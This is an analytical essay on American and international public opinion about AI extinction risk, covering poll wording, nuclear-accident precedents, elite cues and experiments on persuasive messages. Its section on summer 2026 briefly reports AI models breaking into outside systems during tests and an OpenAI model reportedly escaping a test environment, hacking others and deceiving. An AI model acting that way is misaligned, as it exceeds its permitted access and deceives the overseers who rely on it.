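In April 2023, the research group Rethink Priorities gave about 2,400 American adults a list of threats and asked which was most likely to cause human extinction. Nuclear war came first with 42%, pandemics got 8%, and AI came last with 4%. That same month, 12% of the Observatory's participants named AI. The two results are compatible because Rethink Priorities asked only for the single likeliest cause, while the Observatory also counted participants who put AI second or third.

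A few weeks later the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and company leaders signed it. Rethink Priorities asked another sample of about 2,400 Americans whether they agreed with the statement, and 59% agreed while 26% disagreed.

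*Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* (2023) reports the reasons people gave for disagreeing. The most common reason, which 36% gave, was that other problems, often climate change, mattered more. Younger people gave this reason more often than older people. Another 23% rejected the idea that AI would cause extinction, though some of them thought it might do other harm. Others said that AI was not yet a threat, or that people would keep it under control.

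To agree with the sentence, a person has to accept that extinction from AI is possible, that people can reduce the risk, and that doing so belongs near the top of the world's agenda. Fewer than a quarter of the people who explained their disagreement disputed the first point, so a campaigner who responded with a better account of how an AI might escape control would be answering an objection that most of them had not raised. Agreement is also ambiguous, since some of the 59% may have agreed simply because a global effort against any kind of extinction sounds sensible.

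These findings are three years old, and most of the respondents had probably used a chatbot for only a few months, if at all. The balance between "other things matter more" and "that can't happen" could have changed since then. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 48% of Americans expected more good than harm from AI and 31% expected more harm than good. In September 2026, when Quinnipiac asked about people's day-to-day lives, 53% expected more harm and 34% expected more good.

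### How the question changes the answer

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI), an American organisation, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on 10–11 June 2026 and asked in eight ways about federal oversight of advanced AI. The results appear in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| What AIPI asked about | For oversight | Against, or for the lighter option |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety and security standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
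| Mandatory safety testing before release | 71% | 13% |
| A focus on safety review, or on AI's opportunities | 69% | 19% |
| A formal review like the one for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% |
| Standards led by government or by companies | 62% | 24% |
| National-security testing by the federal government | 59% | 23% |

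AIPI has a stake in these numbers because it campaigns for regulation. In *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), it says that it "educates policymakers and the public". *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of every question, and AIPI attached objections to many of the options. But the choice of alternative still matters. The 78% figure came from a question whose other option put all the responsibility for illegal activity on users, which few people of any party would find attractive. Support for the stricter option fell to 62% when the alternative was standards led by the companies.

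AIPI concludes that support for oversight persists when the framing changes, and it does for the proposals on this list. But the proposals differ in substance as well as wording, so the 19-point range doesn't show how much wording alone matters. Someone might want safety testing but object to national-security agencies doing it, for example.

Another result from the same survey shows more clearly how support for a ban depends on the alternative offered. When AIPI offered voters a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's or no regulation at all, 63% chose the ban. When the alternative was mandatory standards, 21% did. Supporters and opponents of halting AI development can therefore both cite the survey truthfully, because voters backed a ban by more than three to one in the first case and rejected it by about the same margin in the second. AIPI found a smaller shift on local data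 centres, where it worded the ban identically in both questions. 57% wanted the ban when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and 38% when the alternative came with safeguards.

The September polls show a similar pattern. Politico offered two positions, and 48% agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause, while 31% wanted it to continue because of the benefits. Quinnipiac offered four, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The most popular option, with 47%, was to slow down. Many people who choose a pause over continuing might well prefer something in between.

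Agree-or-disagree questions have a different weakness, because a person can agree with almost everything. In July 2026, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) reported that 69.5% of Americans thought AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, and 51.7% thought it would have valuable ones. At least a fifth must have agreed with both. Those views are compatible, but we can't tell from either figure which way these people lean. AIPI used the same format for its most striking results, including the 82% who said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it. That statement includes no downside to waiting. International Business Times, in *Almost Three In Four of Americans Fear AI Could Threaten Human Survival* (2026), reports a Quinnipiac question that came closer to naming one, and 81% still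 said safety mattered more than staying at the forefront of AI innovation. Respondents still had to imagine what falling behind would involve.

Naming AI may make people more worried. When YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 41% were very or somewhat concerned. When it named AI in June 2025, 43% were. A consistent public would be at least as worried about "a technology", since that category includes AI as well as nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. The 2-point difference is within the margin of error, but how close the figures are suggests that people answer such questions with whatever example the wording brings to mind.

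Pollsters' published margins of error cover none of these effects, and not all pollsters calculate the margins in the same way. Politico's margin of 2.2 points is what a simple random sample of 2,064 people would give. AIPI's is 4.2 points for 1,007 people, compared with 3.1 for a simple random sample of that size, so AIPI has evidently allowed for the extra uncertainty that weighting creates. It drew its respondents from panels that people choose to join, and neither formula can correct for that. Quinnipiac usually uses a more expensive method. For another survey, in May 2026, live interviewers called random landlines and mobile phones to reach 1,316 adults (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

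### How other countries compare

Americans are unusually uneasy about AI. In a Pew survey of 25 countries, conducted in early 2025 and published that October, 50% of people in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, the highest share of any country surveyed. The share was 16% in South Korea, and the median across countries was 34%. South Korea is a rich country with a large technology industry, so neither wealth nor familiarity with the technology is a simple explanation for the difference.

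Comparable questions about extinction are much rarer. One exception is the Center for AI Safety's statement, which University of Queensland researchers put to about 1,100 Australians in early 2024. Roughly 80% agreed that the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 59% in an American survey from June 2023. Australians may be more worried, though in Pew's survey they were almost exactly as concerned about everyday AI as Americans were. But more than half a year of news about AI separated the two extinction surveys, and different answer scales can shift a result by several points even when people hold the same views. A 21-point gap is a lot for such differences to explain, but nobody has tested how much of it they account for.

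General attitudes toward AI differ greatly between the United States and China, which matters for any agreement that depends on both governments. In the 2019 World Risk Poll, conducted for the British charity Lloyd's Register Foundation, Gallup asked whether AI would mostly help or mostly harm people in the respondent's country over the next 20 years. In China, 59% said it would mostly help and 9% said it would mostly harm. In North America, 47% expected harm. In 2024, the polling company Ipsos asked whether products and services that use AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 83% of Chinese respondents said yes, compared with 39% of Americans.

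These two questions leave open whether the Chinese public takes catastrophic risk seriously. Neither mentioned catastrophe, and the second asked about products, which few people associate with the end of humanity. Americans like chatbots but also worry about extinction, and the same might be true of Chinese respondents, but few polls have asked them. *State of AI Safety in China* (2023), by the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, found only sparse polling on AI risks, along with a general belief that the benefits outweigh the harms.

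### What surveys in China can and cannot show

The first difficulty is access, because foreign organisations need a licensed local firm and official approval to survey people in China. China was not among Pew's 25 countries. International companies that poll there often do so online, and Ipsos warns that its samples in China and several other countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the population. About a fifth of Chinese people do not use the internet, and people who benefit from new technology are likely to be over-represented among respondents. This sampling bias must account for some of the 83%, although no plausible correction would bring the figure down to the American level.

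People may also hide what they think. Researchers can check for this with a list experiment. They give one randomly chosen group a few harmless statements and ask each person how many they agree with, but not which ones. A second group gets the same list plus a sensitive statement. The difference between the groups' average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the sensitive statement, without anyone having to reveal whether they do.

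Robinson and Tannenberg used this method in an online survey in China and reported in 2019 that support for the regime was about 25 percentage points lower than when they asked people directly. Researchers disagree about how much of this gap is due to fear. Stockmann, Esarey and Zhang argued in 2018 that fear does not explain why Chinese respondents overstate their trust in government.

The same thing may not happen with AI. The Chinese government has treated AI as a national priority since its 2017 development plan, so cautious respondents might think it safer to express enthusiasm. But the government also speaks publicly of keeping AI safe and under control, which would make moderate concern a safe answer too. Asking whether an AI could one day escape its makers is probably less sensitive than asking whether the government is managing AI well, or whether it should let American inspectors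 into Chinese data centres. Survey answers become harder to take at face value as the questions get closer to the terms of a treaty.

Comparisons within China are more reliable than comparisons with other countries. If people overstate their enthusiasm by about the same amount every year, a change over time is still informative. So is an experiment in which researchers randomly warn half the participants about AI, since both halves have the same reasons to be guarded. Both kinds of comparison are less informative when almost everybody already gives the favourable answer, because approval at 83% has little room to rise and surveys could miss a real increase.

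Translation limits any comparison of English and Chinese answers. English speakers who say they are "concerned" about something can mean that they fear it or only that they think it deserves attention, and a Chinese translator has to choose a word that may lean toward one meaning. Labels such as "somewhat" and "very" also don't match exactly across the two languages. A version of the Observatory's open question would avoid part of the problem, because people would name a danger instead of picking a degree of worry. If representative samples in both countries answered it in the same month, the results would show whether Chinese people think of AI at all when they imagine how humanity might end.

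## How events, news coverage and trusted figures shift opinion

More Americans now think of AI when a pollster asks how humanity might end, but repeated polls can't show what changed their minds. Hardly any of them have encountered a dangerous AI themselves, so they learn about the danger from news reports, acquaintances and public figures, and their views depend partly on how those sources present it. Nuclear power is the best-measured precedent, because pollsters were already asking about it when reactors failed in 1979, 1986 and 2011.

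### How a minor accident can have major effects

Events that experts consider minor sometimes alarm the public and have serious consequences for society. To explain this, *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) borrows the idea of a signal from communications theory. Signals are pieces of information about a danger, and they pass from an event through "stations" such as scientists, news media, campaign groups, government agencies and circles of friends. Each station drops much of what it receives, interprets the rest and sends on a message that may be more or less alarming than the original. People act on the message, and others react to those actions. After Switzerland burned 200 tons of contaminated cheese, for example, worldwide consumption of that type of cheese, including French competitors' versions, fell by more than a quarter.

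Kasperson and colleagues' main example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979, when part of a reactor core melted. They thought the radiation that escaped was unlikely to kill anyone. But during the crisis, news spread that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor within two days, and the volume of coverage kept attention on the plant. People also asked what the accident implied about other reactors, and Kasperson and colleagues call this implication the accident's signal value. A train wreck can kill many people without causing wide alarm because trains are familiar, but a small failure in a system that few people understand suggests that worse may follow.

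The accident devastated the company that owned the plant, brought stricter rules and more opposition for the whole nuclear industry, and may have made people warier of chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. It may even have added to the physical danger, because operators around the world shut down and restarted their reactors more often for safety checks, and those are the riskiest phases of running a reactor.

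Stations can also weaken signals, and Kasperson and colleagues use this to explain the public's low interest in the risks of indoor radon or driving without a seat belt. Because the framework allows for both effects, it can explain almost any reaction after the fact, which is a weakness. They called it a "fledgling conceptual framework" and left open whether it would ever predict anything. *Social amplification of risk: the media and public response*, a later analysis of 128 hazard events, found that amplification was related to the hazard's characteristics, so it is at least not arbitrary. One part of the process also has experimental support. Jagiello and Hills (2018) describe a study by Moussaïd and colleagues in which people passed a message about a controversial topic along a chain, and the risk it described grew with retelling.

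### Opinion after three reactor accidents

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, widely reported event that draws attention to a danger. The Three Mile Island accident was one, and it initially had a large effect on American opinion. In the Harris poll, supporters of building more nuclear plants led opponents by 26 points before the accident and by 1 point shortly afterwards. Resources' *Public Opinion and Nuclear Power Before and After Three Mile Island* reports that the lead was back to 19 points by August, disappeared for a while in the autumn around the release of an official report on the accident, and stood at 12 points in January 1980. After nine months, a little more than half of the initial drop remained.

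Comparing polls from too few dates can make an accident seem to have caused a change in opinion that came before it. Gallup's *Nuclear Power Plant Fears* reports that 45% of Americans opposed a nuclear plant in their area in June 1976 and 60% did in April 1979, days after the Three Mile Island accident. But Harris had already found 56% opposed in October 1978, and when another poll repeated the question soon after the accident, the answers had hardly changed. Most of Gallup's 15-point rise therefore probably happened before the accident.

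The same accident also affected opinion differently from country to country. According to Resources' *The Accident Heard Around the World*, opposition to nuclear power rose considerably in Canada and Sweden, hardly changed in Japan and West Germany and, if anything, fell in France, even though 76% of the French called the accident serious or catastrophic. An AI agreement would need at least the United States and China, and these polls give no reason to expect that one accident would shift opinion equally in both.

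The April 1986 explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, was far worse and spread fallout across Europe. Hohenemser and Renn's *Shifting Public Perceptions of Nuclear Risk* (1988) compared polls from before and after the accident with estimates of the radiation an average person in each country would receive over 50 years.

| Country | Average dose (millisieverts) | Immediate rise in opposition to nuclear power (percentage points) |
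|---|---|---|
| Yugoslavia | 3.5 | 36 |
| Finland | 0.83 | about 30 |
| Greece | 0.48 | about 30 |
| France | 0.22 | 12 |
| United States | 0.004 | 6 |

Across the countries Hohenemser and Renn compared, radiation dose and the rise in opposition had a correlation of 0.82. Nobody can sense such doses, so people must have learned about them indirectly. Hohenemser and Renn infer that most people formed fairly accurate judgements despite much official confusion. They partly acknowledge other possible explanations. Countries with more fallout also took more visible precautions, such as bans on milk and vegetables, which may themselves have alarmed people.

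Greeks reacted more strongly to Chernobyl than their radiation dose would suggest, perhaps because so many of them had no settled view of nuclear power. Research on Three Mile Island had found that undecided people who turn against nuclear power after an accident tend to stay against it, while some supporters waver and then support it again. This would help explain why almost half of the added opposition remained a year after Chernobyl.

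Opinion doesn't always return to its earlier level. Verplanken (1989), in *Beliefs, Attitudes, and Intentions toward Nuclear Energy before and after Chernobyl*, surveyed the same Dutch citizens two months before the accident and one, six and nineteen months after it. Their attitudes toward nuclear energy became more negative after the accident, recovered somewhat by the sixth month, and by the end of 1987 were more negative than in any earlier survey. Good Authority's *Nuclear accidents and support for nuclear power* describes Dutch election surveys in which opposition to new plants rose sharply and stayed high for about a decade.

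People can also change their minds about a policy without feeling in danger. Renn's *Public responses to Chernobyl* cites a study in which only 15% of West Germans were convinced that the fallout would harm their own health, yet more than 70% favoured banning or at least freezing nuclear energy. If AI is similar, campaigners would not have to make people afraid for themselves to win support for limits.

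The tsunami that wrecked Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011 had a smaller average effect. *Public opinion change after the Fukushima nuclear accident* (Latré, Perko and Thijssen, 2017) analysed answers from 23,331 people in 41 countries other than Japan. Support for nuclear energy fell from 51% to 46.5%. It fell 14 points in China and 1 point in Colombia, and did not fall in Spain. Support fell more in countries closer to Japan, but that pattern disappeared when the analysis excluded China, Hong Kong, South Korea and Vietnam. Press freedom made no clear difference.

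The "before" figure is uncertain, though, because the pollsters asked everyone after the accident, and people had to recall what they used to think. Latré and colleagues suspect that this exaggerated the change. Verplanken's study gives another reason for doubt, because the change people reported in their own views matched the measured change only weakly. Siegrist and Visschers (2013), in *Acceptance of nuclear power*, avoided the problem by surveying the same 463 Swiss people before the accident, just after it and half a year later. Rudolf (2014), in *Public preference of electricity options*, describes the effect they found as only moderate.

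An accident's effect on public opinion becomes very hard to identify over decades. APS's *Public Acceptance of Nuclear Power* attributes lasting American opposition to Chernobyl, and cites a 1999 poll in which 60% opposed building more plants. But in IEEE Spectrum's *Pragmatic concerns fuel nuclear support*, the researcher Eugene Rosa, who had analysed 26 years of polls, says that Chernobyl had little effect. He found that opposition grew strongly in the early 1980s, alongside the build-up of nuclear weapons in Europe. Bisconti Research (2026) reported that 77% of Americans favoured nuclear energy. Questions about "nuclear energy" tend to get more favourable answers than questions about new plants, but wording alone is unlikely to explain so large a change since 1999.

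### A film about nuclear war

On 20 November 1983, about 100 million people watched *The Day After*, a drama on the American network ABC about a nuclear attack on the United States. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) recounts how both sides of the nuclear debate expected the film to change minds. Campaigners for a freeze on nuclear weapons organised viewing parties, while conservatives warned of public hysteria.

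Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and after the day after*, surveyed Americans by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. Views on armaments and nuclear war did not change much, and no new movement followed. The one surprise was that President Reagan gained, because many people had expected the film to discredit his policies. Overpeck reports another poll in which support for the freeze stayed the same, but it had little room to grow because up to eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze in 1982.

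Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, did find other changes when they surveyed people two weeks before the film and again afterwards. Nuclear war had become more salient to them, and they were more likely to say that they intended to act against it. They also felt less able to make a difference and less sure that they would survive a war, or would want to. The film therefore seems to have affected attention more than opinions about policy, although this comparison relies on separate surveys that asked different questions. A campaigner who copied the film might leave an audience thinking about the danger more often and feeling more helpless about it.

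Many of these changes also appeared in people who had not watched the film. Schofield and Pavelchak credit the publicity around it, as one would expect from social amplification. But Soviet negotiators walked out of missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, and a survey taken before and after both events can't separate their effects. Experiments are better at separating effects. Iyengar, Peters and Kinder reported two in *Experimental Demonstrations of the "Not-So-Minimal" Consequences of Television News Programs*. They found that viewers came to see problems featured prominently in the news as more important and gave those problems more weight when judging the president's performance.

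The film also affected Reagan, who wrote in his memoirs that it left him "greatly depressed", but Overpeck finds no immediate effect on his foreign policy. One possible reason for Reagan's gain in the polls is the live interview ABC showed straight after the film, in which Secretary of State George Shultz said that the administration's policy was already based on the view that nuclear war was unacceptable. Some of the people Crossen and colleagues telephoned later that evening may have been repeating what Shultz had just said.

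### Cues from leaders and peers

An elite cue is a signal from a party, leader or expert that people use to form an opinion. John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992) gives the standard account of how these cues work. In his model, the chance that a message changes someone's view is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they accept it once received. People who follow politics closely receive more messages, but they are also better at recognising those that come from the other side, which they reject.

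Suppose a Democratic leader makes an argument about AI. In this example, which uses invented numbers, the Republicans most likely to change their minds are those who follow politics a little. They have a 60% chance of hearing the argument and a 60% chance of accepting it if they do, so their overall chance of changing their minds is 36%. Republicans who ignore politics have a 20% chance of hearing it and an 80% chance of accepting it if they do, which gives 16%. Those who follow politics closely have a 90% chance of hearing it but only a 20% chance of accepting it, which gives 18%.

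When leaders of both parties take the same position, nobody has a partisan reason to resist it, and the more attention people pay to politics, the more likely they are to agree. If the leaders disagree, their most attentive followers divide along the same lines. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. Well-informed people were at first the most supportive, whatever their politics, but informed liberals later turned against the war while informed conservatives mostly did not.

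In some experiments, people follow party cues very closely. Geoffrey Cohen reported in 2003 that students judged a welfare proposal mainly by which party backed it, even when its content ran against their own ideology. In other experiments, people think more for themselves. John Bullock found in 2011 that when participants received a proper description of a policy, its content affected their views at least as much as the parties' positions did. In five survey experiments on foreign policy published in 2017, Joshua Kertzer and Thomas Zeitzoff found that the opinions of ordinary peers influenced participants at least as much as those of political leaders.

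People sometimes trust experts on both sides of a dispute. After Chernobyl, according to Renn, almost a third of West Germans trusted both the pro-nuclear institutions and their critics. A fifth trusted only the pro-nuclear side, and about a quarter trusted only the critics.

Outside experiments, it can be unclear whether leaders are shaping public opinion or responding to it. After Fukushima, supporters of Germany's pro-nuclear governing parties turned against nuclear power. Within three days of the tsunami, Chancellor Angela Merkel had suspended her own plan to extend the life of German reactors. Her voters may have been following her, or she may have anticipated their change of mind.

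YouGov polls since 2023 show American liberals and conservatives moving further apart on the risk of AI ending humanity. Disagreement among political leaders may have caused this gap, but it could also have arisen because liberals distrust the companies involved. If leaders did cause it, Zaller's model implies that the gap should be widest among people who follow politics closely. Pollsters could check this by comparing liberals and conservatives who pay similar amounts of attention to politics.

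### AI in the summer of 2026

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases, disclosed between 30 July and 9 September, in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during tests. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered companies' systems. These incidents were potential focusing events. They caused far less damage than Chernobyl, but Kasperson and colleagues argue that even a small failure can have a high signal value when the technology is poorly understood, as AI is.

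One good survey series ends just before these events. For *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed about 1,300 American adults between 17 February and 20 March and again between 16 June and 19 July.

| Answer | February–March | June–July | Change in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes new data centres in their area | 48.9% | 60.6% | +11.8 (6.9 to 16.6) |
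| Says the government regulates AI too little | 65.4% | 67.9% | +2.5 (−2.1 to 7.2) |
| AI's impact on the United States will be negative | 41.9% | 39.5% | −2.4 (−7.2 to 2.4) |

Only views on data centres clearly changed. Strong opposition to them rose from 31% to 44%, accounting for all of the increase in opposition. The 1,241 people who answered both times shifted by about the same amount, so a change in who took part does not explain the increase. Opposition rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so the change was not just one party's supporters following their leaders, and any cue that mattered must have reached supporters of both parties.

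The cause of the shift is unknown, because the same people lived through four months of news, electricity bills and local disputes, and there is no comparison group that missed them. The flat results also don't rule out a change, since the intervals include a rise of up to 7 points in support for more regulation. Opinion on a nearby building can evidently change while general expectations of AI stay the same, but the survey did not ask about extinction or loss of control, so it can't show whether concern about catastrophe changed as well.

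*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the message-testing firm Engagious, describes two rounds of focus groups with conservative and liberal men and women. Participants turned a dial as they listened to show how they felt about each part of a message. In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, they heard that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

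More details then emerged about an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Engagious, an OpenAI model escaped a closed test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. In the second round, on 13 and 20 August, this story replaced the executives' warnings. Engagious reports that it had a "sizable persuasive effect", that participants no longer dismissed the future dangers as fearmongering, and that many were horrified.

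This fits the idea of signal value, and also Zaller's account, because a story about an event gives listeners no speaker to reject. But Engagious published no scores or numbers of participants, and it changed other parts of the script between the rounds. It added an admission that the danger sounded like science fiction, and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with one that AI is dehumanising. Two weeks of news had also passed. To isolate the effect of the incident, a researcher would have to randomly assign participants to scripts that differed only in that passage, then question them again weeks later.

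Even if the story persuades people, it is unclear what that adds politically, because participants in the first round already supported six proposed safety policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Most participants in the second round had not heard of the Hugging Face incident until Engagious told them about it.

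## Which messages about AI risk persuade people

Campaigners who want governments to limit advanced AI disagree about whether to talk about human extinction. Some think the subject doesn't move most people, and that warnings about jobs and children would get more of them to act. Others think a public that hears only about jobs and children will demand the wrong laws. Several experiments are relevant to this dispute. Some test which messages people find compelling and others test what people believe after reading them, but very few measure what people then do.

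### The case for jobs and children

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue for campaigning on AI's everyday harms. When voters pay little attention to an issue, lobbyists and officials mostly decide it, and Trippenbach and colleagues expect that to favour fast AI development in the United States. They conclude that campaigners have to get voters to pay more attention to AI. They think warnings of extinction have failed to do this because people avoid reminders of death (a claim whose experimental support is in doubt), underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives.

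Google searches fit this account. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare even when the Center for AI Safety published its statement in 2023. Searches for "AI suicide" jumped in August 2025, when news outlets covered the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. But people can search for a story without wanting to do anything about it. Trippenbach and colleagues also acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence that these psychological effects apply to AI. The film *The Day After*, one of the successes they cite, seems to have changed people's attention to nuclear war more than their views on what governments should do about it.

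The strategy Trippenbach and colleagues propose also depends on governments later using measures won on other issues against catastrophic risks. A campaign about chatbots and children, for example, might win mandatory safety testing, independent audits, liability for developers and protection for whistleblowers. They compare this gradual expansion to how separate worries about air quality, biodiversity and energy grew into environmental policy, but acknowledge that lawmakers could stop at age limits for chatbots.

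*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur, describes a more recent precedent. After the British teenager Molly Russell died, a coroner blamed her death partly on "the negative effects of online content", and a debate about harmful posts turned into one about how companies design their platforms. Britain's Online Safety Act covers far more than the harm that prompted it. But the law regulates online platforms in one country. A treaty against superintelligence would need a rival government's consent and a limit on how capable AI may become, and safety tests and audits provide neither.

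### The case for talking about extinction

Soares and Yudkowsky wrote shortly before Trippenbach and colleagues published their message test, so they were responding to the general strategy rather than the test. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, they argue first that steering the conversation to job loss or bioterrorism is dishonest if you really fear extinction. People tend to argue badly for concerns they consider secondary, and listeners notice and may decide that the speaker is confused or hiding something. This is a good argument against pretending, but it has little force against a campaigner who sincerely worries about both children and extinction.

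They also think the detour is usually unnecessary. Soares recalls dinners at which other guests raised AI-assisted terrorism, and an elected official replied that he was more worried about self-improving AI that could wipe out humanity and might arrive within three years. This shows that some politicians take the danger seriously. But politicians who have dinner with Soares are probably more open to the subject than most, and we don't hear from those who declined to meet him.

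Third, they object that campaigns about other harms produce remedies for those harms. They have watched colleagues spend years on AI-assisted bioterrorism without, as far as they can tell, getting anything that would prevent superintelligence. Campaigns about extinction haven't won a law that would prevent it either, so this doesn't favour either strategy. Finally, they fear there is too little time to lead people gradually from familiar problems to superintelligence. They claim no expertise in political strategy and accept that pointing out where the issues overlap could build support.

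The evidence from public campaigns is mixed. The essay on extinction as a first sentence contrasts about 300 people at a London protest by PauseAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risk, with more than 1,800 signatures on a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But signing a petition takes far less effort than attending a protest. ControlAI's *Sign our open statement* warns of human extinction and calls for binding rules, and the campaign reports more than 200,000 signatures and the support of over 100 British lawmakers. Comparing those totals with one small town's petition isn't fair either, but they do show that a message about extinction can attract many supporters.

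The two strategies may suit different audiences, because a lawmaker can spend an hour on an unfamiliar argument, while most voters will give it a few seconds. Campaigners could also combine the two. A script from Engagious did this by starting with present harms, moving to a recent incident and ending with catastrophe, and it worked with both liberals and conservatives.

### What a ranking of messages measures

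To test their view, Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages, drawn at random, and picked the most and least compelling in each set. They wanted to know which messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

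Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did well, with little difference between the three messages on that theme. Existential risk scored lowest, and was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, though it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest participants. Since those weapons are also a catastrophic risk, the test doesn't show that people dismiss every warning about mass death.

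This method is called maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff. In its simplest form, a message's score is

score = (*B* − *W*) / *N*,

where *B* is the number of times participants chose it as most compelling, *W* the number of times they chose it as least compelling, and *N* the number of times they saw it. Every set adds one to *B* for some message and one to *W* for another, so *B* − *W* always adds up to zero across the 18 messages. If all 18 messages doubled the number of people willing to sign a petition, some theme would still come last. The ranking could also look exactly the same if no message persuaded anybody. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to show each message to a separate, randomly chosen group and compare what they believe or do with a group that saw no message.

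The ranking also depends on which messages represented each theme. One about an AI therapist that made its user "doubt what's even real anymore" scored so badly that it pulled down the average for the mental-health theme. Without it, the theme's average was zero, meaning that participants chose its other two messages as best and worst about equally often. The extinction theme might also have scored differently with other messages.

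Averages can also mislead campaigners about which messages recruit activists. Suppose 5% of people find a message more compelling than any other and everyone else finds it the least compelling. It would rank near the bottom, but it might recruit more activists than a message that everyone mildly likes. Even a compelling message may not recruit activists, though. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the issue with politics, often because they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

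Other studies suggest that finding a message compelling, believing it and acting on it are different things. The research group AI Impacts showed about 500 people arguments about AI risk and reported the results in *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*. How compelling people found an argument was only loosely related to how much it raised their estimate of the chance of doom. The arguments that raised this estimate most were about ordinary human processes getting out of control, for instance because technology moves too fast. Arguments that compared AI to a rival species raised it less. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people in two experiments and found that changing people's minds and getting them to act appear to be separate processes.

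Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest movements, has tested action more directly. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, its funding proposal, described a trial that would give randomly chosen groups messages about different AI harms and measure what people intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition. The Lab ran the trial in March 2026 with 3,467 British adults. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* reports that environmental harms scored 100 on the Lab's index of willingness to act, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Over a quarter of all participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

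The trial is better evidence against leading with extinction than the MaxDiff ranking, because people read about one harm instead of choosing between several. But the top score of exactly 100 suggests that the Lab scaled the index to its most successful topic. If so, a score of 14 doesn't mean 14% of people were willing to act, and the gap between 14 and 100 could reflect a large or a small difference in behaviour. The trial also only partly supports a campaign about jobs, because jobs scored well below the environment.

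### Whether extinction headlines distract from present harms

Some critics of AI companies have a different objection to extinction warnings. They think the warnings distract people from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and deepfake pornography. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested this in three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

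Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short introductions, about either existential risks, immediate harms or AI's benefits. A control group read none. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of *The New York Times*. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. The table shows how the ratings of people who read about existential risks differed from the control group's.

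| Rating | First test | Repeat in Study 3 |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 (Study 1) | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 (Study 1) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36 (Study 2) | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42 (Study 2) | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If all of them were false, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce three or four significant results by chance, so they adjusted for the number of tests. Only three effects in the table clearly remained significant after the adjustment: both increases in AI's perceived capability to cause existential harm, and the first increase for immediate harm.

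The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only sign of distraction. It narrowly missed significance after adjustment, and the larger Study 3 found a small increase instead. The simple average of the two results is a drop of about 0.16 on a scale that spans nine points, so a small distraction effect is possible but a large one is unlikely. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, including those who had just read about existential risks.

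The headlines about existential risks had a modest effect even on the belief they were meant to change. They raised it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of the scale's range. When Study 3 measured the same belief on a ten-point scale, the increase was 0.31 points, or about 3% of the range, and was not statistically significant after the adjustment.

These results remove one objection to talking about extinction, but they don't show that doing so gets people to act. They also don't show whether hearing about jobs or children makes people more willing to limit superintelligence. The opposite strategy depends on that effect, and Trippenbach and colleagues rely on analogies with other policy fields to argue for it.

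### Fear and hope

For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, a student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three explained that AI was advancing quickly and could lead to catastrophe if people misused it or lost control of it. The first focused on the danger, the second focused on promising efforts to reduce it, and the third began with fear and ended with hope.

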